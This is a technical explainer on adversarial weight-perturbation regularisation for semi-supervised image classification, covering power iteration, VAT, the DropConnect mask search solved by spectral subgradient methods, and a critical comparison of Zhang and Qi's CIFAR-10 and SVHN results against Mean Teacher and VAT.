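Each multiplication by $S$ multiplies each component of $d$ by its eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue grows relative to the others. For example, if $S=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and $d$ starts at (0.6, 0.8), the first multiplication gives (2.4, 0.8), which we then rescale to length one.

| Steps | Direction $d$ | $d^{\top}Sd$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | 2.08 |
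| 1 | (0.95, 0.32) | 3.70 |
| 2 | (1.00, 0.08) | 3.98 |

The maximum is 4. The ratio of the first component to the second quadruples at every step, from 0.75 to 3 to 12. If we had started from exactly (0, 1), the direction would never have changed, because the first component would have stayed at zero. A random start avoids this almost surely.

The method still needs the product $Sd$, which it gets from the gradient of the output change. Close to zero noise, the output change is about $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}S\delta$, whose gradient is $S\delta$. After a tiny step $\xi$ in the direction $d$, the gradient is therefore about $\xi Sd$, which points along $Sd$. Estimating a second derivative normally takes the difference between two gradients, but the gradient at zero noise is known to be zero, so one is enough. Miyato and colleagues set $\xi$ to one millionth.

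Kim and colleagues change two details. They draw the starting noise from a normal distribution with an adjustable spread. When they take more than one step, they also compute each later gradient at noise of the full permitted length, so those steps respond to the actual output change at that distance, not only to its curvature at zero.

### One training step

With a single power iteration, training on one minibatch goes as follows:

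1. Run the minibatch through the network with weights $\theta$ and store the predictions.
2. Draw a random direction $d$ of length one, with one entry per weight.
3. Run the minibatch again with weights $\theta+\xi d$, and compute the average KL divergence from the stored predictions.
4. Use backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network, to find the gradient $g$ of this divergence with respect to the noise.
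5. Set the noise to $\delta=\epsilon\,g/\|g\|$.
6. Run the minibatch with weights $\theta+\delta$, compute the divergence from the stored predictions, and add it to the labelled loss.
7. Compute the gradient of the total with respect to $\theta$, and use it to update the original weights.

After step 7, the network has slightly better weights and no noise. The next minibatch starts from a new random direction.

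This procedure takes three forward passes and two backward passes for the penalty, and the labelled loss takes one of each, as in ordinary training. Each further power iteration adds one forward pass and one backward pass. Miyato and colleagues give the same count for VAT, $K+2$ backward passes in total for $K$ power iterations, and put the computation at no more than three times that of ordinary training. In practice the ratio also depends on minibatch sizes. In semi-supervised training on colour images, they computed the labelled loss on 32 images at a time and the penalty on 128.

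The quadratic approximation is used only to choose the direction of the noise. Step 6 computes the actual divergence at the chosen noise, so the penalty never exceeds the true maximum for the minibatch. A poor direction makes the penalty smaller than that maximum.

$\delta$ depends on $\theta$, so the full gradient in step 7 would include the effect of changing $\theta$ on $\delta$. Miyato and colleagues leave out the corresponding term in VAT because it takes a lot of computation and makes the gradient noisier, and Kim and colleagues leave it out too. At an exact maximum, leaving it out would not change the gradient, since small changes in the direction of the worst noise do not change the penalty to first order, but after a single power iteration the resulting gradient is only approximate.

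Step 7 can treat the stored predictions as constants, as VAT does, or let them vary with $\theta$, as in Zhang and Qi's formula. For noise on the weights, treating them as constants makes the gradient of the penalty about $S\delta$, so the update mainly pushes the weights in the direction opposite to the noise. These pushes cancel on average because $\delta$ and $-\delta$ are equally likely, but they make training noisier. If the stored predictions also vary with $\theta$, this part of the gradient disappears. The remaining gradient is about $\tfrac12\epsilon^2$ times the gradient of the largest eigenvalue, so the update reduces the sensitivity.

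### The same search on the inputs

VAT uses the same derivation but adds the noise to the input instead of the weights. Its matrix holds the second derivatives of the divergence with respect to the pixel values of one image, and its worst noise is $\epsilon$ times the matrix's top eigenvector. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) describes this matrix in the same terms as the Fisher matrix for weights. The top eigenvector is the most damaging small input change, and the largest eigenvalue determines how much damage that change does.

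VAT uses a separate matrix and noise vector for each image, while the weight version uses a single matrix, averaged over the images in the minibatch, and one noise vector that they all share. Sharing keeps memory and computation manageable. In VAT, the noise vector for a small colour image has 3,072 entries, as many as the image itself. Separate weight noise for each of 128 images would need about 400 million entries, or 1.6 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers, and each image would have to pass through its own copy of the network.

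Miyato and colleagues stress that VAT's penalty depends only on how the predictions vary with the input, so two networks that give the same predictions everywhere have the same penalty. The weight penalty can differ between such networks. For example, in the chain of two weights with score $abx$, evening out the weights lowers the weight penalty without changing any prediction.

### How close one step comes

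Zhang and Qi found one power iteration sufficient in their experiments, but they report no comparison with more iterations. Miyato and colleagues made that comparison for VAT. The direction found after one iteration changed the output much more than a random direction did, and further iterations added little. The error rate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, stayed at about 14.2% with one, two or four iterations. They concluded that the largest eigenvalue must be far greater than the next, and warned that one iteration might not be enough for other networks or data.

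The worst noise may be harder to find for weights than for images, because the matrix involved can have many more non-zero eigenvalues. With ten classes, the probabilities for one image have only nine degrees of freedom, because they add up to one. The matrix that VAT uses for that image therefore has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, and noise in any other direction has no effect on the prediction, to second order. The weight version with a minibatch of 128 images covers 128 predictions at once, so its matrix can have up to 128 × 9 = 1,152 non-zero eigenvalues. In a network with millions of weights, the matrix is large enough to have all of them.

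An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 4, every other non-zero eigenvalue is 1, and the random start has equal components along all the eigenvectors. The table gives $d^{\top}Sd$, whose maximum is 4.

| Noise on | Non-zero eigenvalues | Random direction | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image (3,072 values) | 9 | 0.004 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 3.99 | 4.00 |
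| The weights (3.1 million) | 1,152 | 0.0004 | 1.04 | 1.55 | 3.34 | 3.95 |

The first step makes a very large difference in both cases, because multiplying by $S$ removes every component of the noise that has no effect on the predictions. For a single image, this step also comes close to the worst direction. For the weights, it mostly produces a mixture of directions that affect the predictions, and it takes several more steps for the one with the largest effect to dominate.

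A single step probably works better on real networks than in this example. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which the Fisher matrix has a few large eigenvalues, about as many as there are classes, and the rest are close to zero. If each of the other 1,151 eigenvalues were 1% of the largest, a single step would reach about 90% of the maximum. When several large eigenvalues are close together, one step gives a mixture of their eigenvectors, which is still a damaging direction even if it is not the worst.

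Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained on points in a plane from three bell-shaped clusters. Noise from one power iteration visibly shifted the network's decision boundaries, but random noise of the same length did not. Their main experiments use one iteration, which keeps the amount of computation comparable to SAM's. They report that more iterations give a more accurate estimate but require more computation.

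### What did Zhang and Qi disturb?

The formulas in Zhang and Qi's paper add the noise to the weights, and Yang and colleagues describe the method that way in their survey. The paper's description of the experiments is less clear. Zhang and Qi write that the additive noise enters "from the input layer of samples" and runs through the whole network, with a length of 8.0 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. This could mean that the noise affects the weights of every layer, starting with the one that receives the image, or that it affects the image itself, as in VAT.

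Zhang and Qi's radii seem to come from VAT. In *vat tf*, the code for the longer VAT paper, the training commands set the length of the input noise to 10.0 on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on SVHN for the original images. When training also uses randomly shifted images, and mirrored ones for CIFAR-10, the lengths are 8.0 and 3.5. Zhang and Qi shift and mirror their images in the same way and use exactly these two radii. They also acknowledge in the instructions for their code that some of it comes from another implementation of VAT by the group behind *vat tf*, and many of the command options have the same names.

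A radius means something different for weights than for pixels. If noise of length 8 is spread evenly, it changes each of an image's 3,072 values by about 0.14, but each of 3.1 million weights by only about 0.005. Worst-case noise is not spread evenly, and would point in one of the directions that affect the predictions most. Under a common scheme for choosing initial weights, this network's weight vector would have a length of about 64, so the noise would be an eighth as long as the weights. It would be surprising if tuning on such a different scale had led to the same two numbers.

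Kim and colleagues, who clearly do disturb the weights, use much smaller radii. When they add the penalty to the labelled loss, as Zhang and Qi do, the radius is 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and the largest radius in any of their main experiments with labelled images is 0.5. Their networks have a different design, so the best radius may differ, but 8.0 is 80 times as large as 0.1. This increase multiplies the second-order term by 6,400 and the third-order term, which the derivation ignores, by 512,000. If Zhang and Qi did apply noise of length 8 to the weights, the quadratic approximation might not reliably find the worst direction. Noise of this length is large for images too. Miyato and colleagues describe pictures disturbed at the radius that worked best on CIFAR-10 as close to total corruption.

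This evidence doesn't prove that Zhang and Qi put the noise on the images, as they may have kept VAT's settings for their own method. But neither the paper nor the instructions for the code is clear about where the noise was added. If it was on the images, the error rates for additive noise are evidence about a variant of VAT, and only the DropConnect experiments test what happens when training penalises changes to the weights.

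## How are the worst connections to drop found?

Among all sets of a fixed number of connections, the worst one to drop is the set whose removal changes the predictions on a minibatch the most. Zhang and Qi again approximate this change with a quadratic function. Maximizing it over sets of connections is much harder than maximizing it over noise vectors, because each connection must be either dropped completely or kept unchanged.

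### Dropping as a restricted kind of noise

Give each connection $i$ a number $\alpha_i$, which is 1 if we drop the connection and 0 if we keep it. The altered weight is then $(1-\alpha_i)\theta_i$. As with additive noise, only the second-order term of the Taylor expansion remains, and the problem becomes

$$\max_{\alpha}\;\tfrac12\,\alpha^{\top}Q\,\alpha\qquad\text{with each }\alpha_i\in\{0,1\}\text{ and }\sum_i\alpha_i=k$$

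Here $k$ is the drop ratio times the number of connections, rounded down. The matrix $Q$ holds the second derivatives of the average output change with respect to the $\alpha_i$, taken at $\alpha=0$.

$Q$ is closely related to the sensitivity matrix $S$. Dropping connection $i$ has the same effect as adding noise of $-\theta_i$ to its weight, so $\delta_i=-\alpha_i\theta_i$. By the chain rule, each derivative with respect to $\alpha_i$ equals $-\theta_i$ times the derivative with respect to $\delta_i$. The two minus signs in a second derivative cancel:

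$$Q_{ij}=\theta_i\,\theta_j\,S_{ij}$$

A DropConnect perturbation is an additive perturbation that either leaves each weight unchanged or subtracts the weight's own value from it, setting it to zero.

The same substitution appears in research on pruning, which removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller. *Scalable iterative pruning of large language and vision models* (Rosenberg, Brubaker and colleagues, 2024) uses it to estimate how much the labelled loss rises when several weights are removed together. For a single weight $w_i$, the estimate is $\tfrac12H_{ii}w_i^2$, where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the labelled loss. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Ueno, Hayashi and Kato, 2026) traces this formula to Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1989. Pruning methods often have to assume that training has brought the slope of the loss close to zero,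 but Rosenberg and colleagues get better results when they keep the slope in the calculation. The output-change penalty does not need this assumption, because its slope is exactly zero at any stage of training.

The formula also implies that, when two connections have the same sensitivity $S_{ii}$, removing the larger weight changes the output more. Removing a weight of 0.5 changes it 100 times as much as removing a weight of 0.05, whereas additive noise of a given size would have the same effect on either connection. But removing a smaller weight can have a larger effect if its sensitivity is high enough. A weight of 2 with a sensitivity of 0.1 has an estimated effect of 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 with a sensitivity of 4 has an estimated effect of 0.5. Removing the largest weights first, one of three orders of removal in *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive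 topology* (2026), is therefore only a rough substitute for removing the worst ones.

### Rescaling changes one penalty and not the other

Many networks apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU) after each layer, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If we multiply the weights and biases of one such layer by a positive number and divide the next layer's weights by the same number, the network gives the same output for every input. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) show in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that this rescaling still changes the loss's matrix of second derivatives and can make its largest eigenvalue as large as we like.

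By the same algebra, rescaling divides $S_{ij}$ by the factors that multiply $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, so the product $\theta_i\theta_jS_{ij}$ stays the same. For example, the chain of two weights with score $abx$ has the following matrices for an input of 1, leaving out a constant factor.

| Weights | $S$ | Largest eigenvalue of $S$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1,\;b=1$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 2 | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ |
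| $a=10,\;b=0.1$ | $\begin{pmatrix}0.01&1\\1&100\end{pmatrix}$ | 100.01 | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ |

For DropConnect, the result does not depend on the quadratic approximation. Cutting a connection before rescaling gives the same network as cutting it afterwards, so every mask does the same damage to the original and rescaled networks. Evening out the weights between layers therefore does not change the DropConnect penalty.

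Additive noise can have the same property if it is scaled to the weights, as in Adaptive SAM, a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation. *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2024) shows that Adaptive SAM's updates closely match training against the worst multiplicative change, in which each weight $w_i$ changes by $w_i\xi_i$ and the vector $\xi$ has limited length. A DropConnect perturbation is a multiplicative change in which every $\xi_i$ is either 0 or −1.

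*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) points out that rescaling is only one way to change a network's weights without changing its predictions. The DropConnect penalty can still change under the others. Suppose a hidden unit contributes to the output through one connection of weight 1. If we replace it with two identical units, each with an outgoing weight of 0.5, the predictions stay the same. But cutting only one outgoing connection now removes half of the contribution instead of all of it, so the squared change in the score is a quarter of what it was. Training can therefore lower the DropConnect penalty by spreading a contribution over several connections, without moving the decision boundary. Random DropConnect also encourages this kind of redundancy.

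### Four connections, two to drop

Interactions between connections make the problem hard. Take an invented network with four connections, all with weights of 1, so that $Q=S$:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}4&-3&0&0\\-3&4&0&0\\0&0&2&1.5\\0&0&1.5&2\end{pmatrix}$$

With two connections to drop, there are six possible masks.

| Dropped connections | $\alpha^{\top}Q\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 |
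| 3 and 4 | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 |
| One from each pair (four masks) | 4 + 2 = 6 |

Dropping connections 3 and 4 together does the most damage. Dropping connection 1 or 2 alone does twice as much damage as dropping 3 or 4 alone, but dropping both 1 and 2 largely cancels the effect. Ranking connections by their separate effects would therefore select the least damaging pair.

Pruning has the opposite goal and would choose connections 1 and 2. Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* that pruning methods that judge each weight separately do poorly because they ignore this kind of cancellation. The researchers instead look for a fixed number of weights whose removals cancel each other's effects as much as possible. Finding the worst DropConnect perturbation is the same problem, except that the goal is to increase the loss as much as possible rather than as little as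 possible.

The worst additive noise lies along the top eigenvector of $S$, which is $(1,-1,0,0)/\sqrt2$ and has an eigenvalue of 7. This noise raises one weight of the first pair and lowers the other, which no mask can do, since dropping two positive weights lowers both. Noise of length $\sqrt2$, the same length as the change from dropping two connections, would reach $2\times7=14$, twice as much as the worst mask.

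The signs of the weights matter too. If the second weight were −1 and $S$ were unchanged, $Q_{12}$ would be +3 and dropping the first pair would score 14. Setting both weights to zero would then raise one and lower the other, which is the change the top eigenvector describes.

### Why not try every mask?

Six masks are easy to check, but the number of masks grows very quickly with the number of connections. There are about $5\times10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 connections out of 100. In their experiments, Zhang and Qi drop a fifth of the connections in three layers of a 13-layer network. The smallest of these layers has 131,072 connections, according to the layer sizes that Miyato and colleagues list for the network, so the number of possible masks for it has more than 28,000 digits.

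Problems like this, which optimize a quadratic function of two-valued variables, are called binary quadratic programs. They are NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves all of them in time polynomial in the number of variables. Yu and colleagues and Rosenberg and colleagues both conclude that exact solutions are infeasible for networks of realistic size. Rosenberg and colleagues instead work on small blocks of weights, one block at a time.

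The two standard approximations are spectral methods and semidefinite programming. *A Fast Semidefinite Approach to Solving Binary Quadratic Problems* (Wang, Shen and van den Hengel, 2013) describes both. Spectral methods replace the two-valued variables with a vector of fixed length, which turns the problem into finding an eigenvector. They are simple, but their answers can be poor, and there is no guarantee of how close they come. Semidefinite programming replaces the vector with a matrix and gives tighter bounds. With standard solvers, its worst-case running time grows roughly as $n^{6.5}$ for $n$ variables, or about $10^{33}$ operations for the layer above. Zhang and Qi use a compromise, the spectral subgradient method, which Olsson, Eriksson and Kahl developed for computer vision. Their 2007 paper, *Solving Large Scale Binary Quadratic Problems*, reports tighter bounds than ordinary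 spectral methods, in much less time than semidefinite programming.

### The spectral subgradient method

The method first replaces each $\alpha_i$ with $\beta_i=2\alpha_i-1$, which is 1 for a dropped connection and −1 for a kept one. If $e$ is a vector of ones, the objective becomes

$$4\,\alpha^{\top}Q\alpha=\beta^{\top}Q\beta+2\,e^{\top}Q\beta+e^{\top}Qe$$

The last term is constant. The middle term is linear in $\beta$, whereas an eigenvector maximises a purely quadratic function. To fix this, the method adds one more variable, $\beta_{N+1}$, which must equal 1, and multiplies the linear term by it. With $\bar\beta$ for the longer vector, the part to maximise is

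$$\bar\beta^{\top}L\,\bar\beta,\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}Q&Qe\\e^{\top}Q&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Every vector whose $N+1$ entries are 1 or −1 has length $\sqrt{N+1}$. If we allow any vector of that length, the maximum is $(N+1)$ times the largest eigenvalue of $L$, and the vector that reaches it is $\sqrt{N+1}$ times the top eigenvector. But its entries need not be 1 or −1, and they may correspond to too many or too few dropped connections.

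Lagrange multipliers, which act as adjustable prices for breaking a constraint, push the vector towards a valid mask. There is one multiplier $\mu_i$ for each requirement $\beta_i^2=1$, and another, $\mu_0$, for the number of dropped connections. The adjusted maximum is

$$h(\mu,\mu_0)=(N+1)\,\lambda_{\max}\big(L+\mathrm{diag}(\mu)+\mu_0K\big)-\sum_i\mu_i-(2k-N)\,\mu_0$$

Here $K$ is the matrix for which $\bar\beta^{\top}K\bar\beta$ equals $\beta_{N+1}$ times the sum of the other entries. For a valid mask, the terms with multipliers cancel. So $h$ is at least the value for the worst mask, whatever the multipliers are, and lowering $h$ tightens the bound.

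The gradient of $h$ with respect to $\mu_i$ is $\beta_i^2-1$, computed from the current vector. If an entry is too large, a step down the gradient lowers its multiplier, so large values of that entry add less to the objective. If the vector would drop too many connections, the step lowers $\mu_0$. The term "subgradient" is used because $h$ has a kink, and so no ordinary gradient, at points where the two largest eigenvalues are equal.

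On each minibatch, the procedure is:

1. Estimate the top eigenvector of the adjusted matrix with a single power iteration, the same method that finds the worst additive noise.
2. Change every multiplier by one small step down the gradient of $h$.
3. Take the top eigenvector with the new multipliers and scale it to length $\sqrt{N+1}$.
4. If its last entry is closer to −1 than to 1, reverse the sign of the whole vector. Both signs score equally, but the last entry is supposed to be 1.
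5. Turn the result into a mask, and run the minibatch with those connections cut.
6. Add the resulting divergence to the labelled loss and update the original weights.

As with additive noise, these calculations don't require storing the matrix $Q$. Shrinking each weight by a tiny fraction $\xi v_i$ and computing the gradient of the divergence with respect to the $\alpha_i$ gives about $\xi Qv$. Shrinking every weight by the same tiny fraction gives $Qe$ in the same way.

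Solving for the multipliers properly would take many steps on one fixed matrix. Zhang and Qi instead take one step per minibatch, and $Q$ changes between minibatches because the images and the weights change. Each step therefore moves the multipliers toward a different solution. This keeps the computation manageable but does not guarantee that the bound is tight for any particular minibatch.

### From real numbers to a mask

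Zhang and Qi explain how to choose the sign of the vector, but not how to convert its entries into zeros and ones. Wang and colleagues treat this conversion as a separate step that depends on the application. The obvious rule is to drop the $k$ connections with the largest entries, which guarantees that exactly $k$ are dropped, but the paper does not state that it uses this rule.

On the four-connection example, the rule works if the eigenvector is exact. With all multipliers at zero, the largest eigenvalue of $L$ is 7.11, and the scaled eigenvector is (0.21, 0.21, 1.27, 1.27, 1.31). The valid vector for the worst mask is (−1, −1, 1, 1, 1). The two vectors differ noticeably, but the two largest of the eigenvector's first four entries belong to connections 3 and 4, so rounding gives the correct mask. The extra variable is essential here because the top eigenvector of $Q$ itself is zero for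 connections 3 and 4, and choosing its two largest entries by absolute size would drop the least damaging pair.

A single power iteration is less reliable. The second-largest eigenvalue of $L$ is exactly 7, and its eigenvector raises one weight of the first pair and lowers the other. The largest eigenvalue is so close to 7 that one step hardly separates the two eigenvectors' components. Starting from (0.6, −0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4), one multiplication by $L$ gives (4.6, −3.8, 2.3, 2.25, 1.75). Rounding then drops connections 1 and 3, which scores 6 instead of 7. The shortfall is small here, but Zhang and Qi do not report how close their masks come to the worst ones, even on a layer small enough to check.

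Swapping connections could improve a mask after rounding. Yu and colleagues start from a partly random selection that favours small weights, then repeatedly swap a selected weight for an unselected one when this lowers the estimated damage. If the goal were to increase the damage instead, replacing connection 1 with connection 4 in the example would immediately reach 7. However, Yu and colleagues prune a network once, after training, whereas the output-change penalty needs a new mask for every minibatch.

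### When a fifth of the weights disappear

The quadratic function describes the effect of shrinking the weights slightly, but the method uses it to predict the effect of dropping some of them entirely. If all the weights in a layer are the same size, dropping 20% of them changes the layer's weight vector by 45% of its length. If the weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the 20% largest in magnitude account for 65% of the squared length, so dropping them changes the vector by 81% of its length.

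Rosenberg and colleagues expect the approximation to break down for large changes, and they add a term to their objective that discourages removing large weights. The weights removed in pruning are often small, but a search for the most damaging connections tends to select large weights, for which the approximation is least reliable.

The sigmoid unit with four points at $(\pm2,\pm1)$ shows how wrong it can be. When the boundary is $x_1=0$, the second weight is zero, so every prediction depends only on the first connection. Dropping that connection gives all four points a probability of 0.5.

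| First weight | Estimated divergence | Actual divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

As the weight grows, the estimated divergence falls while the actual divergence rises. At high scores, shrinking a large weight slightly has little effect on the output, but removing it ruins the prediction. The search is therefore likely to favour connections that affect images with uncertain predictions, and it can miss a connection that many confident predictions depend on.

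As in the additive version, the penalty is the actual divergence with the chosen connections cut, so these errors affect only the choice of mask. Larger weights reduced the additive penalty for this unit, but they increase the DropConnect penalty, at least when the search finds the right connection. Larger weights don't always have this effect. If other connections preserved half of each score, quadrupling the weights would lower the divergence from 0.067 to 0.016.

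### Ranking hidden units instead

Adversarial dropout (Park et al.), which masks hidden units separately for each image, avoids the quadratic problem. It starts from a random dropout mask and searches for a damaging mask that differs from it in only a limited number of units. Without this limit, the search might switch off the whole layer, and the network could not learn anything from the result. In the version that needs no labels, the penalty is the divergence between the network's predictions under the two masks.

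Each unit gets a score equal to its output multiplied by the gradient of the divergence with respect to that output. To first order, the divergence is larger with the unit on if the score is positive, and with the unit off if it is negative. The algorithm goes through the units from the largest absolute score to the smallest and switches each one to the state with the larger divergence, until it reaches the limit.

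Suppose five units have scores of −0.9, 0.2, 0.6, −0.1 and 0.4, the random mask has switched off only the third, and the limit is two changes. The algorithm switches the first unit off and the third back on. One unit is inactive before and after these two changes, but the number of inactive units can change during the search, whereas Zhang and Qi fix the number of dropped connections.

The gradient is zero at the random mask for the same reason as at zero noise, so Park and colleagues compute it with every unit switched on. According to the preprint of their paper, the problem does not arise if the network contains other random layers, because two passes then give different predictions anyway. Zhang and Qi's network contains ordinary dropout layers, but their derivation assumes that both passes give the same prediction when no connection is cut. This requires the same random dropout in both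 passes, which they do not discuss.

Sorting the scores is fast and gives the best answer to the simplified problem. But that problem adds up the units' effects as if they were independent, so the scores do not reflect cases where removing one unit compensates for removing another, as with connections 1 and 2 in the example. A quadratic function can include such interactions, although the resulting problem can only be solved approximately.

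Yang and Ji (2019), in *Learning with Multiplicative Perturbations*, use another method to choose masks of zeros and ones, which black out pixels of the input image. They give each pixel a probability of being kept and adjust these probabilities by gradient ascent, using a smooth approximation to random sampling. Blacking out the whole image would usually change the prediction most, so their objective also rewards keeping pixels. A second network can learn to produce the masks and train in the same step as the classifier. They report that training is about 30% faster than with additive noise on the inputs. The same approach might work for connections, but the size of the reward would control the number dropped only indirectly.

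### One layer at a time

Zhang and Qi search for a separate mask in each layer. They do this because it takes less computation, and because a search over the whole network might concentrate the dropped connections in a few layers and block the path from input to output.

This could easily happen in the 13-layer network, where a drop ratio of 0.2 over the whole network would allow about 620,000 cuts and the last layer has only 1,280 connections. Cutting all of those would use 0.2% of the allowance and make the output the same for every image. The penalty would then mostly measure how confident the original predictions were, and hardly reflect how the earlier layers depend on their connections. A separate limit for each layer keeps at least 80% of the connections in every layer. Even so, Zhang and Qi got the best results by cutting connections in only some layers.

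The quadratic approximation is also less accurate when the dropped weights are in different layers than when they are in the same layer. In the chain with score $abx$ and $a=b=1$, dropping either weight reduces the score to zero, so dropping both does no more damage than dropping one, but the quadratic function predicts four times as much. When all the dropped weights are in one layer, the layer's sums change in exact proportion to the weights removed, so errors arise only in the later parts of the network.

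Searching each layer separately ignores the entries of $Q$ that link connections in different layers. The effects of two masks that are each the worst for their own layer may partly cancel, and a mask that does less damage on its own might do more in combination with the other layer's mask. The combined mask may therefore not be the worst one that the limits allow, even if the search within each layer is exact.

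## Which variant lowers error more, and what does combining them add?

Zhang and Qi never trained a network with DropConnect perturbations alone, so their experiments don't show which variant lowers error more. They measured the effect of adding DropConnect to additive noise on only one dataset, CIFAR-10, where it lowered the error from 10.15% to 9.85%. That is 30 fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images. The combined method did better than VAT and another leading method on the same network. However, two earlier papers had already reported slightly lower error, and later methods need far fewer labels.

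### The set-up

Both datasets contain 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and SVHN has 73,257 and 26,032. Each training run uses the labels of a few hundred or a few thousand images and treats the rest as unlabelled.

The network has three blocks of three convolutional layers, which slide small filters of weights across the image. After the third block, the network averages its features over the whole image, and a last layer turns the resulting 128 numbers into ten class probabilities. Earlier papers tested their methods on the same 13-layer design. Zhang and Qi train it with Adam, a standard optimiser, for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 500 on SVHN. The learning rate starts at 0.001 and falls steadily to zero over the last fifth of training.

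In the full method, both perturbations act at once. The noise applies to the whole network, and the mask cuts a fifth of the connections in the second layer of each block. With $\delta^*$ for the noise and $\alpha^*$ for the mask, the penalty is

$$\Omega_\theta=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_{(1-\alpha^*)\circ(\theta+\delta^*)}(x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\circ$ denotes element-by-element multiplication, so noise on a cut connection has no effect. The formula uses a single divergence for both perturbations, so they can reinforce each other or cancel. Suppose the noise and the mask each move an output by 0.1. The squared change is 0.04 if they push in the same direction and zero if they push in opposite directions. Since the sign of the noise depends on a random start, the average squared change is 0.02, the sum of the squared changes that each would cause alone. Adding DropConnect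 therefore usually strengthens the whole penalty, as well as introducing a different kind of perturbation.

### Error rates beside Mean Teacher and VAT

*Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017) introduced Mean Teacher, the main rival besides VAT. This method trains the network to agree with a second copy, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the network's recent weights. The aim is to give the network a better prediction to compare with, rather than a more damaging disturbance as in VAT.

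The table gives the percentage of test images that each method misclassifies, for different numbers of labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 1,000 | CIFAR-10, 2,000 | CIFAR-10, 4,000 | SVHN, 250 | SVHN, 500 | SVHN, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 46.43 | 33.94 | 20.66 | 27.77 | 16.88 | 12.32 |
| Mean Teacher | 21.55 | 15.73 | 12.31 | 4.35 | 4.18 | 3.95 |
| VAT | – | – | 11.36 | – | – | 5.42 |
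| VAT with entropy minimisation | – | – | 10.55 | – | – | 3.86 |
| Both weight perturbations with entropy minimisation | 17.62 | 11.93 | 9.72 | 4.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |

The last row is Zhang and Qi's full method, averaged over ten runs. On CIFAR-10, its error is 3.9 points lower than Mean Teacher's with 1,000 labels and 2.6 points lower with 4,000. With 1,000 labels, both methods' results vary a lot between runs (the standard deviations are about 1.5 points), but a 3.9-point gap between ten-run averages is far too large to be chance. On SVHN, the advantage is under half a point. With 250 labels it is only 0.06 points, although Zhang and Qi's results vary less between runs (a standard deviation of 0.10, against 0.50 for Mean Teacher).

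Zhang and Qi took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers, so the rows also differ in how long and how carefully the networks were trained. The training commands in *vat tf* run for 500 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 120 on SVHN. If an epoch there means the same number of updates as in Zhang and Qi's code, which it may not, Zhang and Qi trained for twice as long on CIFAR-10 and about four times as long on SVHN.

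Reruns of the older methods show how much such details matter. The Π-model's original error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels was 12.36%, but Tarvainen and Valpola got 13.20% from their own version, and Park and colleagues got 12.62%. For VAT with entropy minimisation, the published error is 10.55%, but Cicek and Soatto (2019), in *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning*, got 11.63%. Without entropy minimisation, they got 13.01%, compared with the published 11.36%. They suggest that their optimiser, image preprocessing and learning-rate schedule may account for the difference. The two results for VAT with entropy minimisation differ by 1.08 points, which is more than Zhang and Qi's 0.83-point improvement on the published result.

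*Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Deep Visual Learning* (Chen, Mancini and colleagues, 2022) describes two common tests of whether a method makes good use of unlabelled data. The method should do better than training on the labelled images alone, and its advantage should grow as unlabelled images make up more of the training set. Zhang and Qi's method easily passes the first test, but they do not try the second. Tarvainen and Valpola tried the second with Mean Teacher on SVHN. When they kept 500 labels and added up to 500,000 extra unlabelled images, Mean Teacher's error fell from 4.18% to 2.46%.

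### What DropConnect added

Additive noise, DropConnect and entropy minimisation can each be on or off, which makes eight combinations. Zhang and Qi report results for three of them, all on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels.

| Additive noise | DropConnect | Without entropy minimisation | With entropy minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | – | – |
| Yes | No | 10.15 | – |
| No | Yes | – | – |
| Yes | Yes | 9.85 | 9.51 |

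Additive noise alone gives most of the advantage over published VAT: its error is 1.21 points lower when neither method uses entropy minimisation. Adding DropConnect lowers error by another 0.30 points, and then adding entropy minimisation lowers it by a further 0.34.

The gain from a method depends on which other methods are already in use, so the 0.30 points don't measure what DropConnect could do alone. Cicek and Soatto tested a weight perturbation and VAT separately, together and with neither, always with entropy minimisation. The weight perturbation lowered the error on CIFAR-10 by 3.33 points without VAT, but by only 2.35 points when added to VAT. On SVHN the gains were 1.16 and 0.48 points. The three figures that Zhang and Qi report are compatible with DropConnect alone doing as well as additive noise alone, or much worse.

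It is also hard to tell whether the 0.30-point gain is due to chance. Zhang and Qi do not report the spread of the three ablation figures or how many runs each one averages. In the main table, the full method's error has a standard deviation of 0.31 points over ten runs. If the ablation figures come from single runs that vary as much, a gain of 0.30 or more would appear about a quarter of the time even if DropConnect had no effect. If they are averages of ten such runs, it would appear less than 2% of the time.

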